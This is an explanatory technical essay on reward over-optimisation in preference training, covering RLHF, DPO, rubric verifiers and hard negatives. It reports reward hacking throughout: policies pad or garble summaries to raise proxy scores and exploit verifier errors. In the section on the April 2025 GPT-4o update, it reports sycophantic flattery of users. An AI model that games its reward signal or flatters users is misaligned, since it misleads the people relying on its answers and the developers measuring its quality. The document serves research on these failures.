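# Over-optimisation against learned and self-generated preference signals, and the effect of hard negatives

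## What does it mean to over-optimise a preference signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people like. People compare pairs of responses, developers turn the comparisons into a numerical score, and training pushes the model towards responses with a high score. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as writing a good summary or a tactful answer. But the score only approximates what people want. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and gives this as the reason the optimisation can go too far.

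### A summariser that pads

Suppose developers are training a model to summarise forum posts. They ask people which of two summaries is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the answers. People choose the longer summary slightly more often, partly because longer summaries leave less out, so the reward model learns to score longer summaries slightly higher. When the developers train the summariser to raise its score, the summaries improve at first because they cover more of the post. Later, the easiest way left to raise the score is to add another clause, and the summaries fill up with repetition. The score keeps rising even though readers would say the summaries have stopped improving.

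A real case resembles this simplified one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained summarisers on Reddit posts at OpenAI. People edited summaries to improve them, and the paper compared how often the reward model and other people preferred the edited versions. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model closely matched people on improvements that made the summary longer, scoring the edited version higher 89.2% of the time, while human judges chose it 88.6% of the time. It undervalued improvements that made the summary shorter, for which the figures were 66.0% and 76.2%. (These numbers come from the paper's appendix; the body gives 62.6% and 76.4% for the shortening edits.)

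The same team also heavily over-optimised a summariser against an earlier, smaller reward model. Its summary of a post by a man who wants to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". These summaries were long and kept the rough gist, but they were also garbled, which we would not expect if over-optimisation only added padding.

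The *proxy signal*, here the reward model's score, is the score or label that training optimises in place of what people want. The *gold signal*, here the judgement of readers, is a better measure of quality used to check the proxy. *Over-optimisation* occurs when further optimisation raises the proxy signal while the gold signal stalls or falls.

Because human judgements are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model of 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people. It labelled pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that making the gold model much larger than the proxy imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of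 finite capacity to capture. Because the gold score still comes from a model, this setup doesn't reveal what the gold model gets wrong about human preferences.

Much of the reward gained in training can come from longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to answer open-ended questions, and its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then sorted answers into bins of similar length and measured how much the reward had risen within each bin. The rise within bins made up only 2% of the total gain, compared with 27% in a dialogue task and 53% in technical question answering.

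Longer answers may give the reader more information, so a gain that comes through length is not in itself over-optimisation. Simulated judges preferred the trained model to its starting point 58% of the time. A second run, rewarded only for closeness to a target length, reached 56% with answers about half as long as those from the first. The learned reward model therefore added very little to what a length-based reward could achieve. Singhal and colleagues warn that the simulated judges may also favour length, which makes both percentages less reliable.

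### Overfitting, and signals that were wrong from the start

A reward model overfits when it learns accidents of its training pairs, which leads to errors on held-out pairs from the same source. A reward model that does well on those held-out pairs can still be over-optimised. The pairs contain the sort of summary that the original model wrote, but the trained summariser writes a different sort, on which the reward model hasn't been tested. Gao and colleagues also use length as their illustration. If longer answers were better everywhere in the training data, a reward model will keep favouring longer answers at lengths beyond those in the data, where the rule no longer holds.

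They also point out that one can treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Here the measure is the score on a finite sample. On this view, the distinction between overfitting and over-optimisation is partly a convention. The two still differ in practice, because only a gold judgement of the new policy's own responses can reveal over-optimisation.

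A signal can also be wrong from the start. If the instructions had told labellers to pick whichever summary was longer, training would have followed the labels faithfully, and there would be no reason to expect the early improvement. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that only appeared to grasp a ball. In that case, the labels rewarded the appearance of grasping. They count this gap between labels and intent as a separate source of over-optimisation. Their own set-up cannot measure it, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. In practice the two problems mix, since labels that slightly favour length are a mildly wrong signal and strong optimisation magnifies the error.

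### The machinery

The arithmetic of this enlargement needs a few formulas. The data consist of *preference pairs*: a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ (w for "winner") and a rejected response $y_l$ (l for "loser"). The usual assumption about how people choose is the *Bradley-Terry model*. Each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the scores:

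$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability.

A reward model $r_\phi$ is a network with adjustable parameters $\phi$, typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training picks the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising

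$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The difference inside the brackets, chosen score minus rejected score, is the *margin*.

Next comes the *policy* $\pi_\theta$, the language model in training, with parameters $\theta$; $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it answers $x$ with $y$. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen model, normally the policy's own starting point. Training maximises expected reward minus a penalty for drift:

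$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The *KL divergence* $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are rare under the reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

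This objective has an exact solution. The best policy is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose now that labellers choose the longer of two otherwise equal summaries 55% of the time. A reward model fits this with a score lead of 0.2, because $\sigma(0.2) \approx 0.55$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value behind the final summarisers of Stiennon and colleagues, the solution multiplies the odds of the longer summary by $e^{0.2/0.05} = e^4$, or about 55. If the reference policy wrote the two summaries equally often, the ideal policy writes the longer one 55 times for each time it writes the shorter. Real training stops short of the ideal, so the number is only an illustration. But a preference that the labellers barely had has become close to a rule, with the KL penalty in place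 throughout.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same solution to do away with the reward model. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, since it runs over every possible response. It is also the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. What remains, with the policy in training put in for $\pi_r$, is the *implicit reward* $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. The loss of *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) compares the implicit rewards of the two responses:

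$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This is the reward-model loss with $\hat r_\theta$ in place of $r_\phi$. One network is both the policy and the scorer, and training needs neither reinforcement learning nor fresh samples. The loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, so the chosen response can become less probable during training even as the margin grows. Researchers call this *likelihood displacement*.

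### Three signals and two kinds of data

A trained reward model is the most familiar proxy signal. It is a separate object, which one can freeze, inspect and test.

Reward hacking, the exploitation of a flawed reward, is harder to define for DPO because its implicit reward changes with every update to the policy. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, concede that it "is not well-defined" for such methods. Their gold signal was how often GPT-4 judged the model's summaries better than those in the dataset. By this measure, quality still rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference.

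The remaining signal is the *self-generated signal*, in which the model writes several responses, then grades or ranks them, and these judgements become the training labels. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that even when a different model is the judge, the target becomes one model's approximation of human values, and the reward inherits that model's blind spots. If the same network writes and judges, one would expect the writer and judge to share blind spots as well. Changing the judge would not fix the padded summaries either. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that both reward models and language-model judges diverge from human preferences on length, and that the judges' largest gaps were on length and vagueness.

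Training can apply a preference signal to offline or online pairs. *Offline* pairs exist before training begins and stay fixed. In the standard DPO recipe, developers sample two responses per prompt from the reference policy, collect human labels, and then train. *Online* pairs come from the policy as it trains, so they change as it does, and they have to be labelled during training. Reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model mixes the two, because the policy generates new responses at every step but the reward model was trained on old pairs. (Stiennon and colleagues use "offline" differently, to mean sending comparisons to labellers in large batches and retraining between batches.) The choice of data is largely independent of the choice of signal. For example, DPO can also train on new pairs labelled by a reward model or by the policy itself.

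### Easy and hard negatives

Rejected responses, also called negatives, vary widely in how much they resemble a good answer. Suppose the prompt asks for a proof that the sum of two odd integers is even. The chosen response writes the integers as $2m+1$ and $2n+1$, adds them to get $2(m+n+1)$, and concludes that the sum is even. An easy negative would be a paragraph on what the Pythagoreans thought of odd numbers. A hard negative would be a proof that writes both integers as $2k+1$, adds them to get $2(2k+1)$, and concludes that the sum is even. Its algebra and conclusion are correct, but because it uses $k$ for both integers, it covers only the case where they are equal.

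A *hard negative* is a rejected response that is difficult to tell from a good one. Researchers measure this difficulty in several ways, such as by the margin between the two responses under a reward model, where a smaller margin means a harder negative. A *difficulty schedule* is a rule for changing the difficulty of the pairs during training, for instance from easy to hard.

A scorer can reject the paragraph on the Pythagoreans by topic alone, which teaches it nothing about proofs. The two proofs share their length, tone, layout and last line, so the scorer can't use any of these to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated one exactly the same score. Training on hard negatives, in pairs that differ only in validity, looks like the natural remedy.

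But labels are also less reliable when the two responses are close. Stiennon and colleagues print one comparison, chosen for its difficulty, between two summaries of a post by a bride who dreads shopping for a dress. According to one summary, she doubts whether to try dresses on, but she never quite says so. The other is accurate but misses the gist. Four labellers chose the inaccurate summary and three the accurate one, so if a dataset kept only the majority vote, a model trained on it would learn to prefer the inaccurate one.

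Their agreement rates may reflect the same problem on a larger scale. When labellers compared two summaries from the same 6.7-billion-parameter model, they agreed with one another 71% of the time before the model's preference training and 60% after it, though the second figure has a standard error of about six points. Agreement between labellers and the reward model also fell, from 70% to 62%, and this drop is better established. The improved summaries may be harder to rank, or the policy may now produce summaries that the reward model judges less accurately, but the agreement rates cannot show which.

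Training on pairs like the two proofs might teach a model finer distinctions, or it might make the policy fit the labeller's errors. In the first case, the proxy should stay close to the gold signal for longer under optimisation pressure. In the second, hard pairs are the worst ones to train on, because the two signals disagree most often on them. Which happens probably depends largely on what supplies the labels. A formal proof checker would catch the reused letter every time, whereas a model that grades its own proofs has to detect the kind of mistake it makes itself.

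## How does true quality change as a policy is pushed harder against a learned reward?

Gold quality usually rises at first, reaches a peak and then falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. Some of the gap between the two arises because selecting responses by an imperfect score tends to favour those the score overrates. This selection effect does not by itself explain why gold quality falls.

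### Picking by a noisy score

The proxy score of a response can be written as its gold quality plus an error. In a simple case, quality and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the policy writes many responses and we pick one with a proxy score of 3. It might have a quality of 3 and no error, but a quality of 3 is very rare. A quality of 1.5 with an error of 1.5 is more than nine times as likely, because two moderate values are more likely than one extreme value paired with zero. Quality and error are interchangeable here, so each accounts for half the score on average, and the expected gold quality is 1.5.

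Gao and colleagues prove the general version. With both means at zero and both distributions normal,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold}\mid\text{proxy}=s] = s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the error had a third of the variance of quality, the expected quality at a proxy score of 3 would be 2.25.

The reward model in this example has no bias, since its errors average zero over all responses. They average above zero among the selected responses only because we selected for high scores. Quality still rises by half a point for every point of proxy score, so selection alone makes the gain in quality smaller than the gain in score but never lowers quality. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall in their experiments, and they infer that the errors had some other distribution or that a different mechanism was at work.

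### Rare, enormous errors

Normal distributions have light tails, so very large values are extremely rare. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. Insurance losses and financial returns are often heavy-tailed.

Suppose quality is distributed as before, but the error follows a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom. The expected quality is then about 1.0 at a proxy score of 3, but only about 0.2 at a score of 20. (With normal errors of variance 1, it would be 10 at a score of 20.) A response of quality 10 is so improbable that a score of 20 almost certainly comes from a large error on an ordinary response. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that in such cases the expected quality returns to that of an unselected response as the minimum proxy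 score rises. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the expected quality is no worse than without optimisation.

A KL penalty discourages responses that are rare under the reference policy, but it can give little protection when the learned reward has a heavy tail, because the penalty depends on how rare the high-reward responses are. If a policy copies the reference except that, with probability $\alpha$, it gives a response from a set that has probability $q$ under the reference, its KL divergence is roughly $\alpha\log(\alpha/q)$. Suppose that rewards above 1,000 have probability $10^{-9}$, as they would if the tail shrank like $x^{-3}$. A policy that produces such a response once in a thousand times raises its average reward by at least 1, with a KL divergence of about 0.014 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural). Using rewards above a million once in a million times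 gives the same gain with less than 0.00003 nats. With a light tail that shrinks like $e^{-x}$, the first policy would have a KL divergence of about 1 nat, and using more extreme rewards would not reduce it.

When the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward, almost no KL divergence, and practically unchanged quality. The formula for the ideal policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$, also no longer defines a policy, because the sum $Z$ is infinite. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of quality, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises expected quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound.

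These results concern which policies exist, and training may not find the bad ones. A language model with a length limit also has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards are bounded. The practical question is whether the rewards look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify.

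They also searched for strings that the 7-billion-parameter model scored very highly. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, at a KL divergence of more than 13 nats. This reward model therefore doesn't seem to allow large reward gains at low divergence, though the search covered a minute fraction of the possible strings. Light-tailed rewards also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

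### Measuring the whole curve

Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment on how quality changes with optimisation. A large reward model, the gold model, stood in for human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to written instructions, always choosing the response it scored higher. They trained the proxy reward models on 90,000 of these pairs and held out the rest for testing. In the main runs, the policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters.

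The team optimised against each proxy in two ways. The first was *best-of-n sampling*, which draws $n$ responses from the policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, without changing the policy's parameters. The second was reinforcement learning, which updates the parameters. The team set the KL penalty to zero for most of the reinforcement learning runs.

The KL divergence of best-of-n has an exact formula. Let $u$ be the fraction of the original policy's responses that score below the one picked. For a single random response, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, it has density $nu^{n-1}$, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

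$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

since $\mathbb{E}[\log u] = -1/n$. For $n=16$ this gives about 1.84 nats. Even 60,000 samples give only 10.

Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score $R$, measured from a starting value of zero, fits

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

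with different coefficients $a$ and $b$ for each method and proxy. Roughly speaking, $a$ measures how fast quality improves at first and $b$ how fast the improvement wears off. They arrived at both formulas by trial and error. But they settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and only then ran the experiment up to 60,000, so its success there was a true prediction. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at $d=0$ and can't be right very close to the start.

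Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, $a - 2bd = 0$, so the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$, with height $a^2/(4b)$. (One caption in the paper gives $a/(2b)$ as the maximum score, but it is the location of the maximum.) For reinforcement learning, $a - b\log d - b = 0$, so the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, with height $b\,e^{a/b-1}$.

Here is an illustrative example for best-of-n, with invented coefficients $a=1$ and $b=0.25$:

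| Samples $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 (peak) |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Sixteen samples give 90% of the best possible gain, and 60,000 samples do worse than sixteen. For reinforcement learning with $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, quality would peak at about 20 nats. Lowering $b$ to 0.3 would move the peak to about 106 nats, because its position depends exponentially on $a/b$. In the reinforcement-learning runs, one value of $a$ fitted proxies of every size, while $b$ fell steadily as the proxy grew. On these curves, a larger reward model therefore mostly allows more optimisation before quality declines.

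More labels also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. Policy size had less effect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Responses to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" give some idea of how the text changes. The best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado stirring up sharp debris (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, and the gold score rose back to 0.55. Results for a single prompt are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

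Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. A policy can change a lot in ways unrelated to the reward. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores instead, the results were much more similar, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

They also tried several strengths of KL penalty. At a given distance from the starting policy, a penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect on quality was the same as stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. The later discussion of making reward models harder to exploit covers other kinds of penalty.

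### Why quality falls

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the proxy's failure on responses unlike those in its training data, and they interpret $b$ as a measure of this failure. They think the selection effect makes the initial climb shallower, which is reflected in $a$. They did not test either interpretation directly, because they fitted both coefficients to the gold curve and did not measure the two kinds of error separately.

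Kwa and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion by elimination. Quality should not fall if a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but it did. They therefore think that error and quality depend on each other, and that responses that exploit the proxy tend to have features people dislike. The padded and garbled summaries described earlier are an example, because the repetition that raises their score also makes them worse to read.

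They also give an example of how easily dependence between quality and error does damage. Suppose quality is normal with variance 1, and the error has variance 4 for responses of middling quality (between −1 and 1) but is zero for all others. This reward model is unbiased at every level of quality, and it scores the best responses perfectly. But if the bar for the reward score is high enough, nearly every response that clears it is a middling one with a large error, so expected quality can't climb past 1. If the error had variance 4 everywhere, expected quality would climb without limit as the bar rose. Removing the errors on excellent responses makes the proxy worse to optimise, because those responses no longer get the large positive errors that would lift them over the bar. A reward model's average error is therefore a poor guide to its safety under strong optimisation, though I would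 not read this as advice to add noise.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge two other possible explanations. A better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or OpenAI's models may have had heavy-tailed errors that the open ones lack.

### The same curve with rubrics

More recent work replaces the reward model's single number with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. A language model, called the verifier, marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share marked as met. Explicit criteria might be harder to game than a single learned score.

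Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on medical and science questions. A single verifier, either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, marked the answers during training. A panel of three still stronger models from different companies marked the same answers against the same rubrics, for evaluation only. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

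At each checkpoint, the team took the criteria that the verifier had newly credited and measured what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected. Under the weaker verifier, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The verifier's reward kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Under the stronger verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Scores on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, are consistent with the panel's judgements. The policy trained with the weaker verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

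The verifiers' most common mistake was to credit an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. The weaker verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy therefore seems to have exploited kinds of error that were there from the start more than it found new ones. However, the categories are broad and based on descriptions drafted by a language model, so they could hide some new kinds of error.

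A better verifier did not fully solve the problem. After training with the stronger verifier on medical questions, a panel of three judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. If language-model judges favour length, as Singhal and colleagues suspected, that bias would have helped the trained model, so it can't explain the preference for the original.

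Mahmoud and colleagues point to the balance of the rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise faults, such as false statements, carried only 8.6%. Listing the facts that a good answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead or ramble. Training raised the share of content criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is correlational because the team did not change the weights to see whether quality recovered. They also ran each configuration only once.

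### Away from the training questions

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined how the same kind of training affects answers on other benchmarks. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded answers to questions that were not in the training data.

For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics, the stronger judge's score rose to 31.2% at around step 240 and then declined. GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the stronger judge's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, and late in training every answer ran to the length limit. Strictness alone would not explain these declines, because it would lower the whole curve by a constant amount. Yang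 and colleagues acknowledge that a judge whose errors change as the policy changes could still produce them.

Their remedy, rubric dropout, leaves a random subset of the criteria out of the reward at each training step, so a trick such as opening every answer with a bulleted list earns credit only some of the time. With about half the criteria left out, the 8-billion-parameter model's average gold score over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores hardly changed in medicine and rose by about two points in science. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, so dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Leaving out 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than leaving out none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which a prompt's answers differed most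 also did worse than the ordinary rubric.

The smaller gains may be noise. Yang and colleagues repeated only one of their settings, the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions. The first dropout run scored 26.2%, three points above the model trained without dropout, but the second scored 23.1%, about the same as without dropout. The seven-point improvement in science is less likely to be noise. They also tried dropping similarly worded criteria together, so that a near-copy of a missing criterion could not keep rewarding the same trick. This did better than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, but in the repeated setting it was compared with the weaker of the two ordinary runs and would not have beaten the stronger one.

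### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

These experiments compare a proxy with a better model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what seems to be a related failure in a public product. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

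OpenAI trains ChatGPT models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. Lambert's *Lecture 9* makes the stronger claim that the ratings "overpowered" the primary rewards.

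Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy. In a small user trial, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway based on the user trial. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. This one therefore tested the model partly against the same kind of signal that training had just rewarded, so it couldn't substitute for a gold signal.

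The GPT-4o sycophancy episode is good evidence that user ratings can be informative and still dangerous to optimise. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up, though, records how an answer felt at the time. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (2025)*, OpenAI conceded that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

We can't learn much about the shape of the curve from the OpenAI case. OpenAI published no measure of quality against training steps or KL divergence, and no comparison with a model trained without the ratings. It made several changes at once, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed. We also can't tell whether the model first improved and then deteriorated under the new signal, as the policies of Gao and colleagues did, or whether agreeable answers were the wrong target from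 the first step.

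## Why do methods without a separate reward model over-optimise too?

In most of the experiments described so far, a scorer graded the policy's new answers throughout training, so the policy could find answers that the scorer overrated. DPO on a fixed dataset has no such scorer, yet quality still rises and then falls. The main reason is that a preference pair constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of two responses. If both become less probable, the lost probability goes to responses that nobody has compared.

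### The same curve on a fixed dataset

The 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues was the first systematic study of the problem. They took Pythia models (an open family of language models) with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, fine-tuned them to summarise Reddit posts, and trained them for one epoch, a single pass through 92,000 preference pairs. They compared DPO with two relatives, identity preference optimisation (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), using seven values of $\beta$ for each. If $m$ is the margin in implicit reward between the chosen and the rejected response, the losses for one pair are

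$$\text{DPO: } -\log\sigma(m) \qquad \text{IPO: } (m-1)^2 \qquad \text{SLiC: } \max(0,\,1-m)$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. SLiC's loss is zero once the margin reaches 1, and IPO's rises again beyond that point. None of the three losses has an explicit KL penalty. $\beta$ limits the policy's drift from the reference indirectly, because the implicit reward is $\beta$ times a log ratio. With a small $\beta$, the policy has to move further to reach the same margin, so its "KL budget" is wide.

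On 256 held-out posts, all three methods produced the rise and fall in GPT-4 win rate mentioned earlier. With wide KL budgets, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after about a quarter of the epoch, then got worse as their KL divergence kept growing. The decline began before the models had seen most of the pairs even once, so repeated passes over the same examples can't explain it.

The smallest model drifted furthest and began to decline almost at once. The largest did better, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. SLiC did about as badly as DPO, even though its loss stops falling once the margin reaches 1, so margins that grow without limit are not the whole explanation. Even a margin of 1 can require a drastic change. With $\beta = 0.05$, the odds between the two responses have to change by a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million.

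The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, fits about as well as the formula. The data show that win rates rise and then fall, but they don't determine the exact shape of the curve. With 256 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points.

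Length was an obvious possible cause, so the team added a length penalty to DPO for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but quality still declined, possibly more steeply. The policy must have been exploiting something besides length.

The training statistics also could not be used to decide when to stop, because neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking preference pairs had much relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models both ranked pairs more accurately and wrote better summaries.

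### What a preference pair leaves open

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain a single comparison, in which A beat B. Here are two very different policies:

| | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.091 | 100 |
| Second policy | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9899 | 100 |

For a fixed reference policy, DPO's loss on a preferred response A and a rejected response B depends only on the ratio of the probabilities the policy gives them. Suppose two policies both make A about 100 times as likely as B, but the first nearly always gives A, while the second nearly always gives C, a response nobody has judged. If the reference gives each of the three responses a probability of one third and $\beta$ is 0.1, both policies have a margin of 0.46 and a loss of 0.49. The implicit reward is higher for A than for C under the first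 policy, and lower under the second.

A separate reward model trained on this comparison would also have to guess C's score. But developers could inspect that guess, or correct it with more labels, before training a policy on it. In DPO the guess is already part of the policy. (Online variants of DPO can collect labels for C once the policy starts to produce it.)

The policy that training reaches depends on how the model represents its responses. If each response had its own adjustable score, DPO would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's alone. Starting from equal probabilities, training would arrive almost exactly at the first policy. But a language model uses the same parameters for all responses, so an update that raises A's probability relative to B's also changes C's, in a direction that the loss does not control.

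Rafailov and colleagues tested this with a small recurrent network that made three choices in a row, so it had a limited set of possible paths. They trained it on a single preference between two paths. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths outside that pair. When they repeated the DPO run, the probability went to different paths, as expected if the loss doesn't determine where it goes.

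Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, consider an extreme case in which no response appears in more than one pair and each has its own parameter. Every recorded choice then looks like a certain preference, and the loss is lowest when the chosen response is infinitely more probable than the rejected one. A policy can achieve this by reducing the probability of every rejected response to zero while keeping the chosen ones barely above zero, which can leave nearly all its probability on responses outside the dataset. Changing $\beta$ affects how fast training approaches such a solution, but doesn't rule it out.

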